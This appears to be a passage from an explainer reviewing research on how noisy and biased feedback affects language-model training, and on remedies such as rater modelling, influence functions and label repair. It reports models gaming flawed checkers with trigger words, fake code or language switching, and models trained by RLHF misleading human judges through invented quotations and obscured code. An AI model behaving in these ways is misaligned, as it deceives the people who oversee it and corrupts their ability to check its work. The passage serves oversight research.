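With 20% random reversals, the expected difference is −0.2 for every right answer and +0.2 for every wrong one. Even a model that could predict these differences could raise its reward only by being right more often. In the second example, the difference is +0.1 for plainly wrong answers and +0.9 for convincing wrong answers, so the model can raise its reward by learning what makes a wrong answer convincing.

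A model can learn to exploit mistakes in human judgement by trial and error, if it sometimes gives answers that benefit from them and training reinforces those answers. A model that understands human error well could also work out in advance which mistakes people will miss. More capable models may therefore find weaknesses in human judgement that a weaker model would never discover by chance.

### Random reversals in training data

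Researchers can add random errors at a known rate by reversing some labels in a set of comparisons. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reports such tests with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In one setting, the trained model's answers beat those of the starting model 85.4% of the time with the original labels, 80.4% with 20% of labels reversed and 69.8% with 40% reversed. Across four settings, the lowest win rate with 40% reversed was 54.5%, so training still helped slightly even in the worst case.

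A positive J preserves the order of the answers on average, but a finite set of labels may not reveal that order. When 40% of labels are reversed, J is 0.2, and finding out which of two closely matched answers people prefer takes about 25 times (1/0.2²) as many labels as it would with no reversals.

Some training methods reduce the damage by giving less weight to comparisons that fit poorly with the rest. One of them, Dr. DPO, had win rates of 88.2%, 88.2% and 81.6% in the first setting above. The gain was smaller in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), which introduced the method. There, as reversals rose from 0% to 40%, the share of comparisons that the model ranked correctly fell by 8.4 points with DPO (from 63.6% to 55.2%) and by 7.4 points with Dr. DPO (from 66.2% to 58.8%).

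A developer who knows the rate of reversals can correct for it. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) derives a training objective that is right on average despite the reversals. This method resembles the correction for imperfect raters but assumes the same rate for every comparison. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lets the rate depend on the comparison, which is more realistic because some pairs are harder to judge than others.

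Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores, can also tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the language model Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics problems with the scores reversed on 40% of them. Its accuracy on a standard test rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the scores were correct. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4. A positive J therefore does not guarantee successful training.

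### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random and systematic errors. The researchers trained small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, with a program checking the answers. With a correct checker, the models improved from about 20% of answers right to about 90%. The researchers then introduced one kind of error at a time into the checker.

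Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. A checker that wrongly rejected right answers in a common format had the same effect, because the model learned to avoid the format. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English caused only a longer delay, because one model switched to Chinese and another added repetitive English words that caused errors in the language detector.

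Wrongly accepting answers did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, almost every answer received the full reward by about the 50th of 500 training steps. The model stopped improving because good and bad answers received the same reward.

In other runs, the checker accepted every answer that contained a certain word, either "Certainly" or "python". Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. The model trained with "Certainly" opened its answers with the word and mostly kept reasoning correctly, while the model trained with "python" wrote something that looked like computer code and made up the output. For one sum whose answer was 79.637, it gave about −33.05.

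Egashira and colleagues explain the contrast with a measure called conditional advantage. It is how well answers containing the trigger score on average under a correct checker, relative to other answers to the same question. If answers with the trigger are already common and tend to be worse than average, rewarding them can destroy the skill. If they tend to be better, learning usually stalls at a lower level. Rare triggers that go with bad answers tend to disappear before the model learns to use them.

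The initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how training will end. In one test, the researchers halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted, leaving only those on one side of the right answer. The checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training, but the trained models did worse, perhaps because its one-sided errors trained them to overestimate or underestimate.

AI judges have similar weaknesses that nobody planted. In one case that Gupta and Joshi review, a judge tended to approve phrases that introduce an argument, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:". A human judge would notice that at once, so human oversight is more vulnerable to errors that look like good work than to obvious failures like this one.

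### Which errors a student copies

A model that learns from human answers may do better than the people who gave them. In 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this by training strong models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on labels from weaker ones. They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

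The ceiling is the accuracy of the strong model when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student recovers half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. But they recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred, the task closest to ordinary training from human feedback.

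The researchers compared labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places, to see which errors a student copies. In one test, the labels came from a simple classifier that used only some of the information available to the student, so the student could imitate it easily. The student was hardly more accurate than these labels. When the researchers instead reversed correct labels at random to create the same number of errors, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

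Other errors followed an obvious rule, such as mislabelling the longest questions, and students learned these quickly. In the most extreme test, each question came with the supervisor's opinion, either "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect". The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. A training method that reinforced the student's own confident answers had recovered about 80% on the original tasks but recovered only 4.6% in this test.

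Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, which is encouraging. But Burns and colleagues warn that a very capable model may be excellent at predicting what people will say, whereas their students were poor at imitating smaller models. With unlimited data, a model trained only to match the labels should imitate the supervisor perfectly, including every consistent mistake.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

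In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training from human feedback makes mistakes harder for people to catch. They distinguish the true reward, the reward people would give, and the reward used in training, which usually comes from a model of human ratings. A trick that fools only the reward model does limited harm if people notice it, but one that also fools people can survive their review.

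The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and one on judgements of similar answers. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each story answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The last column of the table covers questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

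| Task | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. After training, the story model supported wrong answers with selective or invented quotations. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

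*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the experiment's code. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story, so they could reward a plausible argument but not check it. The code also cut short about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task.

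They repeated the training for one of the three settings, stories with the general reward model. When both the model and the reward model had the full story, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They had also switched to a newer language model and asked it to reason step by step. When they kept those changes but shortened the stories again, accuracy hardly improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but it may not be the only reason for the original result.

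Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers still stands for the models Wen and colleagues trained. But the finding is weak evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect, because those models had little chance of earning a higher reward by being right. It is more relevant to tasks on which neither the model nor its judge can find the right answer, since persuasion may be the easiest way to gain approval on them.

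Theory supports the same concern when people see only part of what a model does. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove that, under certain conditions, training on such feedback will always make a model hide poor performance, go out of its way to impress the evaluator, or both. For example, a rater who sees only a log of a program's activity may give higher marks to a system that keeps errors out of the log, and adding raters who see the same log would not help.

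### Modelling the raters

One remedy is to include raters' unreliability in the reward model. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards that the model is trained to estimate. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the formula to account for how well an annotator's choice is likely to match their real preferences. In a test where annotators were likely to give unreliable feedback, the resulting model put more weight on factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods did.

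*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns a separate trust value α for each rater and multiplies the difference in rewards, r_A − r_B, by it. If A's reward is one unit higher than B's, a rater with α = 2 prefers A 88% of the time, one with α = 0 chooses at random, and one with α = −2 prefers A only 12% of the time. The last rater is still useful because the method can reverse their answers.

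In simulations where reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones, the method learned the correct direction about 99% of the time. It needs that majority because reversing every reward and every trust value doesn't change any predicted choice, so the comparisons alone cannot show which version is right. If most raters shared a bias, the method could trust them and reverse the answers of the minority who were right.

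Another approach is to model raters' mistaken beliefs. Suppose a rater approves a program because the AI system falsely reports that it passed every test. Training that takes the approval at face value rewards the false report. A developer who knew what the rater believed could infer that the rater values programs that pass their tests. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* develops the theory of this approach. The approach addresses systematic error directly, but different combinations of values and beliefs can sometimes explain the same feedback equally well.

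### Finding and repairing wrong labels

A developer can also look for the labels that do the most harm. Influence functions estimate how a model's performance on a trusted set of examples would change if one training example counted slightly more. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used them to find comparisons in which annotators preferred an answer for its length. The trusted set contained comparisons where the better answer was short.

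They applied the method to a public dataset of human preferences from Anthropic, and people reviewed the 100 comparisons that it ranked as most harmful. The reviewers judged 47 of these to be mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 too close to call. Among 100 comparisons chosen at random, they judged 13 to be mislabelled, 69 correct and 18 too close to call. Checking the comparisons that the method ranked highest found more than three times as many wrong labels as checking at random. But automatically reversing the labels on those 100 comparisons would have corrected 47 and spoiled 38, so someone still needs to review them.

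The method also depends on knowing which biases to look for. Min and colleagues planted errors that favoured long answers or flattery, then used a trusted set designed to expose each bias. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, detection scored 0.80 for length and 0.71 for flattery. As few as 50 trusted examples were enough. The score for length fell to 0.62 when the trusted examples came from a different dataset. If the experts who supplied the trusted set shared the raters' bias, the method could flag correct labels as harmful.

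*RLTHF* (2025) used a model to flag human labels as wrong, and reversed 25% of the labels in one dataset and 20% in another. Training on the altered labels gave better results on both, which suggests that the changes removed more errors than they added. Correcting labels this way is much cheaper than human review, but a model that makes the same mistakes as people will leave those mistakes in place.

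*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) uses raters' comparisons to repair the example answers a model trains on. When a rater prefers the model's answer to the original example, the researchers replace the example with that answer, then retrain the model on the revised set. They tested this on mathematics, programming and instruction-following. Small AI models or people under time pressure supplied both the examples and the comparisons.

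DPO brought little or no improvement under these conditions. The model learned the errors in the comparisons when DPO could change it freely, and could not unlearn mistakes from the original examples when the researchers restricted those changes. Repairing the examples worked better in every setting they tested, though a bias that made raters consistently prefer a bad replacement would still enter the data.

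### Collecting more labels

More labels reduce the effect of random errors, but they make a consistent bias more likely to determine which answer scores higher. Suppose judges accept a convincing wrong answer 90% of the time and the right answer 70% of the time. After one verdict on each, the wrong answer has more acceptances 27% of the time, fewer 7% of the time and the same number otherwise. After 25 verdicts on each, it has more acceptances about 95% of the time.

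A smaller number of correct labels can be more useful, especially when they replace the most damaging errors. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) studies models trained partly on their own labels. Its method estimates how much the training signal would change if a correct label replaced the model's own, and uses the labelling budget where the change would be largest. This prevented training from collapsing, while other ways of choosing which labels to correct did not.

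Egashira and colleagues found that using a correct checker once every ten steps was enough to overcome most of the plateaus, but they had to use it every second step to prevent the collapse. In most cases, the model kept producing the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning, which satisfied both checkers. Regular expert checks might likewise keep a model's work accurate without removing the habits that appeal to ordinary raters.

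Anthropic also suggests training only on easy tasks that people can label correctly, hoping the model will carry the skill over to harder ones. This avoids teaching it the mistakes people make on hard tasks, but developers still need a way to check whether the skill carries over.

### What these remedies would face in oversight protocols

None of these studies tested a remedy inside debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling. Most of the work on rater models and wrong labels used ordinary training from preferences or example answers. Hosseini and colleagues used simulated raters and control tasks such as robot movement. The experiments with extra correct labels used automatically scored answers.

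Random errors should be fairly harmless in debate if the honest side has a clear advantage. If it would win 60% of debates without errors, and judges reverse 20% of their verdicts at random, it still wins 56%. But correcting the rewards would require knowing the reversal rate for the debates that trained systems produce, and the induced questions can change during training. Influence functions would need a trusted set of similar debates with known correct outcomes.

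In amplification, the model H′ learns to imitate the person, so it could copy any mistake that follows a simple rule, much as the student models of Burns and colleagues could. Before using its answers to train the next model, developers could compare them with careful expert answers to the same sub-questions to see whether H′ had copied the person's bias.

Recursive reward modelling would need such checks at every layer, since each assistant influences the ratings that train the next. Correcting a bad label might require more than retraining one reward model. If training on the label had led a summariser to leave out contradictions, the developer would also have to collect new ratings of the novels people had judged from its summaries.
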